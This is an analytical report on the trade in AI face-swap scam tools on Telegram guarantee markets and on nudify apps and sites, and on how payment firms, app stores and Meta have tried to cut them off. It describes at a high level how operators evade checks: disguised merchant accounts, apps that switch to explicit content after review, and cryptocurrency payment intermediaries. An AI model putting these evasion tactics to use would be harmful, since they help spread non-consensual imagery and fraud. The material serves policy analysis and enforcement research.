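Payments are in USDT, a stablecoin issued by the company Tether. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to hold a fixed value, in this case one US dollar, so a deposit or escrow payment is worth the same when the market releases it. Buyers can also send USDT directly to one another, mostly over the TRON blockchain, and so avoid many of banks' money-laundering checks. But unlike Bitcoin, USDT has an issuer that can freeze it. In RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* (2026), Tom Robinson of the tracing company Elliptic argues that the markets rely on just two technology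 companies, Tether for payments and Telegram for hosting.

### How little of the volume pays for AI

Huione Guarantee handled at least $31 billion in transactions from 2021, by Robinson's figures, which makes it the largest illicit online market on record. Very little of that paid for imitations of people. Most listings were for other things, mainly money laundering but also stolen data and fake investment sites. Laundering inflates the volume because the whole sum laundered passes through the market, while a software sale adds only its price. If a vendor launders $1 million for a hypothetical 10% fee, the market's volume rises by $1 million, though the service cost $100,000.

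Deka's *Chainalysis Warns AI-Powered Scams Flourish on Huione's Platforms* reports a narrower figure from Chainalysis, that Huione's vendors of scam technology received at least $375.9 million in 2024. TRM estimates that the whole market took in $60 million a day at its 2024 peak, so it would have taken in about that much in six days. The Chainalysis figure still includes many tools that have nothing to do with AI. Income for AI vendors rose 1,900%, or twentyfold, from 2021 to 2024, but without a starting amount we can't tell how large it was.

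Haotian AI's $4 million equals about 0.01% of Huione's $31 billion, and some of it may have come from sales elsewhere. According to DL News, Huione hosted dozens of vendors selling generative AI for scams. Fifty vendors earning as much as Haotian AI would have taken in $200 million, or 0.6% of the total. The real share is probably lower, since Haotian AI is one of the better-known vendors.

Even small spending on AI can matter if it makes scams more profitable. Chainalysis found that scams with traceable payments to Chinese AI vendors took in $3.2 million on average, compared with $719,000 for other scams. Their median daily revenue was $4,838, compared with $518. The Asia Times reprint presents this as AI-enabled scams extracting 4.5 times more money, but operations that are already large and well organised are also more likely to buy software.

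Other results in the same report strengthen that doubt. Scams that used certain phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as ordinary ones, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. A kit costing a few hundred dollars is very unlikely to multiply a scammer's income by 688. The differences mostly reflect that serious operations make these purchases, and the same may be true of payments to AI vendors. The comparison group also includes scammers who use AI, because Chainalysis notes that many buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which it cannot see.

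### After Telegram's removals

On 1 May 2025 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, moved to cut Huione Group off from the US financial system. On 13 May Telegram removed thousands of Huione Guarantee's channels, as well as Xinbi's. Huione announced that its market was closing and sent vendors to Tudou Guarantee, a similar market in which it held a 30% stake.

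TRM measured the effect by tracing wallets. A blockchain is a public record of transfers between addresses, so an analyst who can identify a market's addresses, for example because vendors send their deposits there, can add up the money arriving before and after a ban. The results below combine TRM's July 2025 analysis with TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026).

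| Service | First two months after the ban | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | Daily intake rose from $30 million to $40 million, then returned to $30 million | Fell by nearly 100% |
| Tudou Guarantee | Daily intake rose nearly 70-fold | Fell by about 74%, then closed |
| Xinbi Guarantee | Daily intake rose by almost 90% | Nearly double its pre-ban level by December 2025 |
| Huione Pay, a wallet service | Up 50%, then settled about 10% above its pre-ban level | Not given |

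TRM's July analysis describes Huione Guarantee's $30 million a day as half of its 2024 peak, but the market was already at that level just before the ban. On these figures, the removals had not reduced its volume by July. According to CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*, Elliptic reported in June that merchants had moved to Tudou immediately. Adding the rows together could count the same dollar twice, because Tudou had no wallets of its own and its vendors kept their money in Huione Pay.

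TRM found former Huione vendors trading on Tudou with the same wallets, which is much better evidence of displacement than exists for synthetic intimate imagery. Dawoud and colleagues did not trace any sellers from MrDeepFakes to Fiverr.

Wallet tracing misses addresses that analysts haven't yet identified, so its totals tend to rise later. Chainalysis first put cryptocurrency scam revenue for 2024 at $9.9 billion, then revised it to $12 billion. Tracing companies also count differently. TRM puts Xinbi's total since 2022 at more than $36 billion, while Elliptic puts it at at least $24 billion. TRM's figure includes ordinary currency, and TRM estimates that only $17 billion came in, so its larger total probably counts much of the same money again on its way out.

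### Arrests and sanctions

Tudou closed in early 2026, which Robinson attributes to pressure from Chinese police after the fall of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that US authorities accuse of running scam compounds. Cambodia arrested Prince Group's chairman, Chen Zhi, in January and sent him to China, and Huione Group's chairman followed in April. FinCEN had finalized its rule against Huione in October 2025. In June 2026 it proposed extending the rule to a related company and any successors, and the FBI seized some of Huione's infrastructure, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*.

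These actions overlapped, so it is hard to say which closed the markets. Chainalysis credits FinCEN with shutting down Huione, while Robinson places the Telegram ban immediately before the closure. Still, the sequence suggests that removing channels did less lasting damage than the later pressure on owners and their finances.

Total volume may have fallen in 2026. By Robinson's figures, Tudou handled $14.6 billion before it closed. If nearly all of that came after the May 2025 ban, Tudou averaged $50 million to $60 million a day. Xinbi, the largest market after Tudou's closure, was handling about $35 million a day. Unless smaller markets took the difference, some of Tudou's business disappeared or moved to places analysts don't track. Robinson warns that dozens of identical markets are ready to replace the leaders, but he gives no volumes for them.

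Xinbi survived in large part because Telegram left its new channels up. After the May 2025 removals, it returned to the app and grew to more than half a million users. Asked why it allowed this, Telegram said it no longer prohibited guarantee markets because they helped Chinese users get around their government's limits on moving money abroad. Some customers may well use them for that. Robinson replies that Xinbi deals almost entirely in services for scams, and what is sold there supports his claim.

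On 9 September 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Xinbi, along with the developers of a wallet and a messaging app it had adopted in case it lost Telegram again. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that the authorities obtained a warrant to seize its Telegram channels and, with Tether's help, took $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets. More than 4,600 vendors had been on the platform the week before. The money was about a day and a half of Xinbi's turnover, so losing the channels and the use of USDT probably did more damage. Xinbi told users it would switch to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. The totals analysts published that day can't show whether its customers followed.

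None of these measurements isolates AI impersonation. A face-swap vendor accounts for so little of a market's volume that its sales could double or stop without visibly changing the total. Haotian AI was still willing to supply its software to 404 Media's reporter in 2026, about a year after Telegram removed Huione's channels. This shows that a seller can stay in business after losing the market where it advertised, though one vendor's survival doesn't prove that sales held up across the trade.

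### Comparison with the trade in intimate images

Most buyers of synthetic intimate imagery appear to be individuals spending small sums on something that earns them nothing, whereas a scam operation treats software as a business expense. Even a $10,000 licence would cost an operation that takes in $3.2 million only 0.3% of its revenue. Higher prices should therefore deter far more nudify customers than fraudsters, unless the increase is enormous.

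Face-swap vendors and nudify sites may differ less in size than their customers do. Lakatos's estimate works out to about $424,000 a year per nudify site. Haotian AI is one of the best-known face-swap vendors, but its $4 million is a running total rather than a year's income, so it may earn only a few times as much as an average nudify site.

Nudify sites and guarantee markets also depend on different companies. Many nudify sites take cards or PayPal and find customers through search engines, while the guarantee markets settle in stablecoins and recruit on Telegram. A card company's refusal to process payments would hardly affect a vendor paid in USDT. Tether, which issues USDT, can freeze a scam market's money, but that would do little to a nudify site that also takes cards. Telegram matters to both trades because it also hosts nudify bots.

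Both trades use face swaps, and Fiverr has hosted sellers of explicit AI work and, according to Delgado's article, of fake influencer videos. But there is no evidence that the same people sell to both kinds of customer. The two trades most likely overlap in sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim pays. Robinson includes it among the scams behind an estimated $442 billion in worldwide losses in 2025. A gang could use a live face swap to win someone's trust and a nudify app to make the sexual image. Many nudify sites accept cryptocurrency, so researchers could check whether wallets already linked to scam groups have paid them.

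## Payment companies

Payment companies' own rules and contracts allow them to refuse to serve nudify sites. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives payment networks no specific duties, as Payment Expert's *US Attorneys General press payments firms to act on AI image monetisation* (2025) notes.

### How a card payment reaches the seller

When a customer buys $20 of credits on a nudify site, the checkout page sends his card details to a processor. The processor passes the payment request through the seller's acquirer and the card network to the issuer, the bank that gave him the card. The issuer checks his account, looks for signs of fraud and approves or declines the payment within seconds. If it approves, it later pays the acquirer through the network, and the acquirer credits the seller with $20 minus fees.

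Some companies combine these roles. Stripe and Square, for example, sign up small sellers under their own arrangements with acquirers, so a new seller can take cards without dealing directly with a bank.

| Company | What it can see | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The buyer, the seller's registered name and a code for its type of business | Stops that bank's own cardholders |
| Card network | The same seller details, across many banks | Can shut the seller out of the network by requiring acquirers to drop it |
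| Acquirer | The seller's application, owners and total sales | Closes the account until the seller finds another acquirer |
| Processor | The seller's website and checkout | Ends the service until the seller finds another processor |

Payment companies don't see the images that customers make. Customers buy credits first and spend them later, so the payment record looks the same whether they generate a nude image of a colleague or edit a landscape photo. Buzz, the credits used on Civitai, worked the same way. A payment company therefore has to judge a site as a whole, which helps explain why its demands can be so broad.

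Customer complaints don't help much either. Card companies catch many dishonest sellers because buyers dispute the charges, but a man who got the image he wanted has no reason to do that, and the woman in the image has no payment to dispute.

### What the networks require on consent

Since October 2021, Mastercard has required acquirers to certify that sites selling adult content can block and remove illegal material. The sites must verify the age and identity of everyone who uploads the content or appears in it, and have documented consent. They must also review material before publication and resolve complaints about non-consensual content within seven business days.

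Mastercard designed these requirements for sites that publish performers' videos, and a nudify site may publish nothing. But if an acquirer applied them to the 20 nudify sites that Gibson and colleagues studied, all would probably fail, because none checked for consent.

A broader Mastercard rule, 5.12.7, bars any transaction that is illegal or that Mastercard thinks could damage its brand. Its examples include images of non-consensual sexual behaviour. Visa also has special requirements for adult content. Both networks can penalise an acquirer for a seller's violations, so an acquirer has good reason to drop a seller it has doubts about. The networks have used this power against large companies, including Pornhub, where they stopped card payments in 2020 over unlawful videos.

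### Sellers who disguise what they sell

These rules work only if the acquirer knows what the seller does. An operator who expects a refusal can apply in the name of another business with a harmless-looking website, then send customers there to pay. The acquirer assigns the wrong business code, and the issuer sees an ordinary purchase.

Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) traced this practice at Clothoff and three related sites. Together, the four sites had used or tried to use more than a dozen payment providers, sometimes passing off credits as video-game goods. One account on a gaming marketplace sold image credits about 200 times in a week. According to CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says*, other fronts pretended to sell flowers or photography lessons.

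After Bellingcat contacted the companies, PayPal and Patreon removed accounts, an account at Stripe stopped working, and the gaming marketplace G2A suspended two sellers. The companies could act quickly on a specific tip, but they had not found these accounts themselves, or had not acted on them. PayPal told CBS News that it had banned Clothoff a year earlier and closes its front accounts when it finds them, but Clothoff often opens new ones.

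Closing a front account hurts the seller more the sooner it happens. Suppose an account makes 200 sales a week at $10 each and costs $500 to replace (both dollar figures are invented). If it lasts four weeks, it takes in $8,000, and replacing it costs about 6% of that. If the payment company closes it after three days, it takes in about $860, and replacing it costs about 58% of that.

In 2026, ISD searched the 181 nudify sites in its study for the names of payment companies. It found Square on 39, Stripe on 27, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14. A site can display a logo without being able to take the card, so these figures don't measure how many sites had working accounts. The figure for Square may also be too high if the software picked up the word "square", which image tools use for a picture's shape.

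ISD traced payments on 28 of the busier sites and found card options that ran through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer pays by card and the intermediary converts the money into cryptocurrency for the operator, so the card network may see only a purchase from the intermediary. One site with more than a million visitors a month also recruited people to collect payments through their personal accounts, so closing one collector's account would do little to disrupt it. The site advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month for this work.

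### What worked against spam

Payment pressure has a better record against sellers who advertise through spam e-mail. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues identified the companies that spam-advertised sales of drugs, replica luxury goods and software depended on. They placed more than 100 orders and recorded which acquiring banks handled the payments. Three banks served more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Web hosts and domain registrars were more numerous and easier to replace.

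McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed sellers of counterfeit drugs and software for two years in *Priceless* (2012). Brand owners made test purchases and reported the accounts that received the money to the card networks, and banks closed accounts as a result. Some sellers found new banks, while others dropped the complaining company's products or stopped trading. Repeated reports mattered because a seller could recover from one closure more easily than from a series of them.

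Nobody knows whether nudify sites depend on so few acquirers, because no one has published a similar map for them. A researcher could make one fairly easily by buying credits without uploading a photo. The main ethical problem would be giving money to the operators.

Other conditions are less favourable to payment pressure than they were for spam. Customers in 2011 had few practical alternatives to cards, whereas most nudify sites in the 2024 sample also took cryptocurrency. Drug and software companies also had money at stake and enough staff to make test purchases month after month. A woman whose colleague bought a fake nude of her usually doesn't know about it, so a regulator, a charity or the card networks would have to make the test purchases. Payment pressure also doesn't affect people who make images with free software on their own computers.

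### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai had investors and a site that anyone could inspect, so it could not easily pose as another business and negotiated instead. Civitai (2025) wrote in October that payment processors had told it in January to remove all explicit content or lose the ability to take payments.

Civitai tried smaller concessions first. In April it added several categories to its moderation system to meet processors' needs, according to its *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025). 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the new rules banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes. Civitai also demonetised likenesses of real people and made them harder to find.

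These changes did not satisfy the processor, which Civitai did not name. On 20 May Civitai announced that card payments would stop on the 23rd, but the processor left a day early. Civitai said in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that some payment firms treated generative AI sites as high risk, especially if they allowed mature content. Civitai kept the April rules anyway, because specialist processors would not discuss taking it on without them.

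Before the cut-off, Civitai encouraged users to buy annual memberships and large packs of Buzz. It then offered gift cards and experimented with cryptocurrency. The number of users buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September.

Losing card payments may not explain all of this fall. Some people who stocked up on Buzz in May would not have needed more by September, and others may have left because of the new content rules. Civitai gave no revenue figures, so the remaining buyers may have spent more or less than before. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite Civitai's turn to cryptocurrency as an example of how sites adapt when processors withdraw, but four months later the site had fewer than half as many buyers.

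Evidence on how many images people made is weaker. In *Beyond the Peak* (2025), a Civitai user calculated that published generations in the first four days of July were 12% below the average for the same days in March to June, and blamed the April rules. Four days that include a US holiday are a poor basis for a trend, and the tally leaves out images that people kept private or made elsewhere.

Card payments returned in October through Stripe, but only on a separate site without explicit content. Civitai split its currency to make this possible. Users could buy Green Buzz by card and spend it only on the new site. Explicit content stayed on the main site, where paying was less convenient and explicit images required Yellow Buzz. Users could no longer spend Blue Buzz, which they earned for free, on explicit images, but they could still use it to train LoRAs. Unlike a single currency, the split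 gave Stripe some assurance that card payments were not funding explicit images.

### Why Civitai banned real people

On 22 May, two days after announcing the loss of card payments, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including non-sexual ones. The company said in its *Policy Update* (2025) that the ban was required to continue talks with specialist payment partners, and that it had to finish the removal that week. It also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed on 19 May, and the European Union's AI Act.

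The TAKE IT DOWN Act alone doesn't explain the scope or the deadline. It deals with publishing intimate images, whereas Civitai's ban covered even fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. The Act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up the removal process it requires, and Civitai had begun restricting likenesses in April 2025, before the Act became law.

The model host Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic models and models of real celebrities. It attributed the change to payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Because both hosts gave the same reason, it is less likely that Civitai was using processors as an excuse.

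Still, the law probably influenced the processors' demands. A new federal crime makes a site full of likeness models a riskier customer, even if the models are legal. Civitai also chose which demands to accept. It spent most of 2025 refusing to remove explicit content from its main site, but banned likenesses of real people within days. Payment pressure seems to have determined when Civitai acted, while the new law and years of bad publicity made likenesses easier to give up than explicit content. The processors' messages, which are not public, could show whether they would have demanded the ban without the Act.

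### The attorneys general's letter

On 22 August 2025, 47 attorneys general, from 44 states and three territories, wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple. They asked each company how it identifies and cuts off sellers of deepfake intimate imagery and of the tools for making it (State Attorneys General, 2025). They also asked the companies to commit to doing more, and said they should search for these sellers instead of waiting for reports.

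In the letter, the attorneys general asked the companies to enforce their existing policies but made no explicit legal threat. They cited Bellingcat's investigation and Civitai's loss of card processing as signs that some companies had begun to act. Florida was one of six states that did not sign. A spokesperson for its attorney general told Payments Dive, a trade publication, that "more needs to be done".

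Mastercard told Payments Dive that it had zero tolerance for unlawful activity and investigated cases it saw or learned of, but it did not promise to search for nudify sellers. The other five companies did not immediately comment, and no formal reply from any of the six appears to be public.

There also seems to be no public record of a payment company cutting off a named nudify seller since the letter. Companies may have closed accounts without announcing it, as they often do. ISD found payment brands on dozens of sites about seven months after the letter, but it has no earlier survey of the same sites for comparison. If the companies published how many nudify accounts they had closed and how long each had been open, outsiders could judge whether enforcement was getting faster.

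### The cost to lawful adult work

Critics object that payment companies also get legal material removed, with no court or legislature involved. Their main example is from July 2025, when Valve removed many adult games from its store, Steam, and the smaller store itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. Both were responding to payment companies, after the Australian campaign group Collective Shout had lobbied those companies over games depicting rape and incest.

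Mastercard and Valve gave different accounts of who was responsible. Mastercard (2025) said that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allows all lawful purchases. Valve told Kotaku (2025) that Mastercard had refused to speak to Valve directly, but that processors had rejected Steam's policy of distributing legal games and had cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7. Both accounts could be accurate, because Mastercard can write a vague rule and leave processors and acquirers to apply it, and they may refuse legal material to be safe. A game developer then has nobody to appeal to, because each company can say that another is responsible.

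Smaller businesses are less able to resist payment companies. Itch.io said it was looking for other processors and was less able than Valve to push back, according to PC Gamer's *Itch.io is 'actively reaching out to other payment processors' after pressure from*. 404 Media reported that Stripe dropped WishTender, a wishlist service used by dominatrixes, in 2024, soon after adding "fetish services" to its list of banned businesses.

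A Collective Shout campaigner told Biometric Update that payment processors have a right to decide what services they provide, and that itch.io would probably restore many of the games. The first argument would be more persuasive if sellers had many processors to choose from. Because they have few, a refusal can help stop nudify sites, but a mistaken one also does more harm to everyone else.

The attorneys general asked for action against non-consensual imagery and wrote that they did not want to infringe the companies' First Amendment rights. Civitai's processors had gone further and demanded the removal of all explicit content, including pictures of people who don't exist. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe refused adult businesses while processing payments for sites that produced non-consensual AI pornography.

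A better test would be whether a site lets customers make sexual images from a stranger's photo without checking that the person pictured agreed. Most of the games removed from Steam would pass because their characters are invented, and so would an adult performer selling pictures of herself. A nudify site without such a check would fail even if its terms of service required consent. A payment company could usually apply this test by looking at the site's features and sign-up process, without deciding which kinds of legal pornography it finds acceptable.

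## App stores and advertising

When a customer buys credits inside a phone app, Apple or Google normally collects the money, so either company can cut off a seller's income as well as its downloads. They can also test the app themselves, whereas a bank sees only a payment record. Both companies also sell advertising in their stores' search results, and have sold some of it to makers of nudify apps.

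### How an app gets into a store

Apple and Google check apps against their rules before listing them. Google bans sexual content and any app that claims to undress people, even as a prank. Apple bans pornographic material and anything "just plain creepy".

Some apps pass review even though they can make nudes, because their developers didn't design them for that. A developer connects a photo editor to an AI model without adding a nudity filter, and a reviewer who tries a few ordinary edits sees nothing wrong. Other developers deceive the reviewer with what Apple calls a bait-and-switch. Because an app can display pages from the developer's own server, the developer can show a harmless service during review and replace it with a nudify tool after approval.

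Both stores also base age ratings on what developers report about their own apps. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, a January 2026 report by the US watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, describes a video app that turned a photo of a clothed woman into a video of her dancing topless. The app was rated 13 and up on Google Play and 9 and up in Apple's store. Google says an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its store.

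The stores keep up to 30% of what customers spend inside an app. The video app charged $19.99 for a weekly subscription, so a store could keep up to $6 a week from each subscriber.

Developers can also pay to appear above the ordinary search results. Apple selects these ads by relevance and bid, and Google by the advertiser's keywords. A second investigation, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, found that the first result in three of seven Apple searches was an ad for a nudify app. Google showed a scrolling row of sponsored apps, some blatantly pornographic. Autocomplete in both stores suggested searches that led to more such apps.

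### Three audits in 2026

The January investigators searched both stores for explicit terms and tested dozens of the top results, plus dozens more apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC shared. They uploaded AI-generated photos of women who don't exist and asked each app to undress them or to put a clothed woman's face on a nude body. They used only free features, and when an app had none, they relied on the templates it displayed.

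They found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could show a woman nude, partly nude or in minimal clothing such as a bikini. Of these, 38 were in both stores, so they found 64 different apps. The often-repeated total of more than 100 counts those 38 twice.

In April the group tested apps more systematically. It used new accounts, entered seven search terms, and tested the first ten results for each. Of the 46 different apps in Apple's results, 18 (39.1%) could undress women, as could 20 of the 49 (40.8%) on Google Play. Grok was not in the tally because it refused the test requests.

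The third investigation, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), came out in October and looked at minors' access to these apps. The group set up four accounts for a 13-year-old boy in the United States, two with Apple and two with Google. One account in each pair had parental controls that limited it to apps rated for his age and required a parent to approve every download. The testers entered 14 search terms, many of them for general photo and video tools, and tried the first 15 results for each. The accounts had access to 135 nudify apps, and each could download dozens, with or without parental controls. A parent who relied on the age rating could easily have approved one of these apps.

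| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| How testers found apps | Explicit terms and a list from CNBC | Seven terms, first 10 results | 14 terms, first 15 results |
| Apps that could undress someone | 64 | 18 on Apple, 20 on Google | 135 |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Revenue per download | $0.17 | $0.25 | $0.71 |

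### What the $3.9 billion counts

The download and revenue figures are estimates by AppMagic, an analytics company, and they cover all uses of each app. If one prompt makes a popular photo editor produce a nude, the editor's entire revenue is included in the total, even payments from people who only wanted to remove a stranger from a holiday picture. The $3.9 billion therefore doesn't measure spending on nudification. Hypothetical shares of 1% and 10% would put that spending at $39 million and $390 million.

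October's total is 33 times January's mainly because the October searches found bigger apps. Real spending could not plausibly have risen that much in nine months. The average app in October had earned about $29 million, compared with $1.8 million in January. By October both stores had blocked four of the most explicit search terms, and Apple had blocked a fifth term, so most of the results must have come from more general searches, where large mainstream editing apps rank highly.

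The January figures have the same flaw on a smaller scale. They include a dress-up app with more than 10 million downloads. Its developer said the app was never meant to undress anyone, and he released a stronger filter when the investigators contacted him.

*Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) mistakenly treats the $3.9 billion as the two companies' own revenue. If customers paid that sum, a 30% commission on all of it would be about $1.2 billion, and most of that probably came from ordinary editing.

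Narrower categories of app earn far less. An Indicator review of analytics data, reposted in beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used* (2026), suggests that ten of the top-earning unsafe face-swap apps in Apple's store netted a total of about $186,000 in a month, or roughly $2.2 million a year at that rate. This figure too includes revenue from harmless swaps.

### Ordinary apps without a filter

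The Tech Transparency Project mostly searched for apps that undress people. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) instead used an innocuous search for face-swap apps, ignored sponsored results, and collected 420 listings from the two stores. The researchers could test 155 of them. Most of the rest didn't let users combine two photos of their choice, didn't work, or were no longer available.

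For each app, the researchers tried to put four AI-generated faces onto four nude bodies. They varied sex and skin tone because nudity filters can be less accurate for some groups. All four swaps worked in 109 apps (70%). The rate was 80% in Apple's store and 59% in Google's. Another 16 apps refused only some attempts, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*.

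None of the apps was listed as a nudify tool, so a store can't find them by reading their listings. Banning every app with the underlying capability would also remove a lot of harmless software. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) describes distinguishing a nudify service from a general image editor as an open research problem, because each technical step is common in legitimate tools.

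Apple and Google don't need to know what a developer intended to require a filter. They could run a test like the one by Daffalla and colleagues before approving any app that edits photos of people, and reject those that fail. Some developers can evidently add a filter when they have a reason to. Three apps that the Tech Transparency Project retested in the spring had stopped producing nudes since January, though they would still put women in bikinis.

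Requiring a filter doesn't settle how strict it should be. The group counts bikini pictures as a violation of Google's ban on apps that degrade or objectify people. One developer replied that swimwear isn't sexual, and another said Google had reviewed its bikini templates and cleared them. Apps that produce only bikini pictures can still be used to humiliate someone, but including them raises the number of "nudify" apps in these reports.

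### Apps that change after approval

A pre-approval test would not catch a developer who hides the nudify function from reviewers. In November 2026 WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 linked apps and domains that posed as services such as pet portraits, language lessons and fitness coaching. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed the apps' code. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his explanation that each newly downloaded app contacts a server, which controls whether the app shows its explicit version. One apparent trigger was the user arriving through an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the apps were traced to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

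The "more than 400" figure is a count over time. According to the Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), AI Forensics found records of 444 apps, of which 27 were on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store on 11 September. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week. A developer working at that speed can treat each app as disposable, much as Clothoff's operators treated their payment accounts.

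*More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) reports that the 27 Google apps had about 350,000 downloads between them. That is far fewer than 5.5 billion, but these customers are much more likely to have wanted what the app secretly offered. The network also shows a gap in the Tech Transparency Project's method, because a tester who installs such an app from a store search would probably see the pet portraits and judge it safe.

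Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED gave it details. Apple said the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had then changed the website that supplied their content. Google had removed most of the apps it hosted before WIRED contacted it, which suggests that its own checks had some effect.

### Letters, new rules and removals

In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). US law generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, and courts have often applied that protection to app stores. According to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits*, Chiu tried to get around this protection by focusing on the companies' payment systems and commissions.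 The argument is that a company that processes a sale and keeps a share does more than host someone else's content. The 13 apps are a small share of those found that year, but a successful claim on these grounds could apply to all of them.

Apple changed its rules on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it about the teenage accounts. The guidelines now explicitly prohibit apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and are stricter about hidden features. Apple acknowledged in its announcement that both were already forbidden. The new wording may make rejections easier to explain, but Tsai, a software developer, argues that app review can't prevent bait-and-switch, only punish it afterwards.

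Closing accounts can also hurt honest developers. Phillip Shoemaker, the former head of Apple's review team, writes that since about the middle of 2026 the team has been closing developers' accounts for dishonesty without apparent oversight. He cites a notice to one AI photo developer that identified no app, date or screenshot. A developer whose account is closed loses every app in it, while the network WIRED described could presumably continue under another name.

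Another Google rule deals more directly with disguised apps by prohibiting developers from benefiting from deceptive or sexually explicit advertising, wherever the ads appear. 404 Media's *Google Bans Face Swap App for Advertising Deepfakes on Porn Sites* reports that Google suspended an app under this rule because its ads on deepfake pornography sites promoted its ability to make non-consensual sexual videos. Advertisers have to tell customers what an app does, so ads can reveal a purpose that the store listing conceals. Apple has had trouble with the same kind of app, according to 404 Media's *Apple’s Huge “Dual Use” Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away*.

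Most of the recorded removals came after a journalist or researcher contacted the companies. After the January report, Google removed 31 apps and Apple removed 28 by its own count, or 27 by the Tech Transparency Project's. After the April report, Apple removed 15 apps, and Google removed seven and was suspending others. The October testers found that removed apps still worked on phones that already had them. Removing an app from the stores therefore keeps out new customers but may not affect existing ones while the developer's server stays on.

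The three audits can't show whether the number of nudify apps rose or fell during 2026. The count went from 64 to 135, but the October testers entered twice as many search terms as in April and looked further down the results, in categories the earlier audits had barely touched. The audits also don't show whether the stores got faster at removing apps, because none measured how long an app had been able to undress people before its removal. There is good evidence of turnover, since 43 of the 420 face-swap listings that Daffalla and colleagues collected had gone from their original addresses before testing, without any publicity.

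The clearest improvement is in search. In April, all seven terms returned results in both stores. By October, both companies had blocked four of them. Blocking the obvious terms may deter casual users, but more determined ones can search for a photo editor instead.

### Advertising on Facebook and Instagram

Meta bans ads for nudify services on Facebook and Instagram, but at least one service has relied almost entirely on them. In January 2025, three CrushAI domains had about 240,000 visitors, 90% of whom came from Facebook or Instagram, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic*. The operator bought ads through Facebook pages with AI-generated profile pictures and sent visitors through a series of new web addresses. Quartz reported that researchers counted at least 8,010 CrushAI-related ads in the first two weeks of January.

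Meta apparently screened ads less strictly than ordinary posts. When AI Forensics uploaded the same nude images as both, Meta promptly removed the posts but left the ads up.

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind CrushAI, in Hong Kong. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) also describes blocking links to nudify sites and hiding results for related searches. Meta said it would build technology to detect ads for nudify apps and would share the web addresses it found with other technology companies.

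Ads for other services kept appearing. Indicator counted more than 25,000 nudify ads on Meta's platforms in 2025. In September 2026, Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* reported at least 11,336 since February. That is about 1,600 a month, roughly a fifth fewer than the 2,100 a month in 2025.

CrushAI's burst of advertising in January 2025 may account for the entire fall. If Indicator's total for that year includes those 8,010 ads, the remaining eleven and a half months averaged about 1,500 a month, slightly fewer than in 2026. Meta may have stopped CrushAI, its largest offender, without reducing ads from others. Even whether it stopped CrushAI is uncertain, because there seems to be no published count of CrushAI's ads or referred visitors after the lawsuit.

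Researchers' ad counts differ widely, which makes any trend harder to trust. AI Forensics identified more than 84,000 ads since January 2026 that matched the pattern of the network WIRED investigated, over seven times Indicator's count for a similar period. The two used different methods, and neither could be sure of finding every ad. Some nudify ads lead to scams that never deliver an image, so the number of ads isn't a reliable measure of working services.

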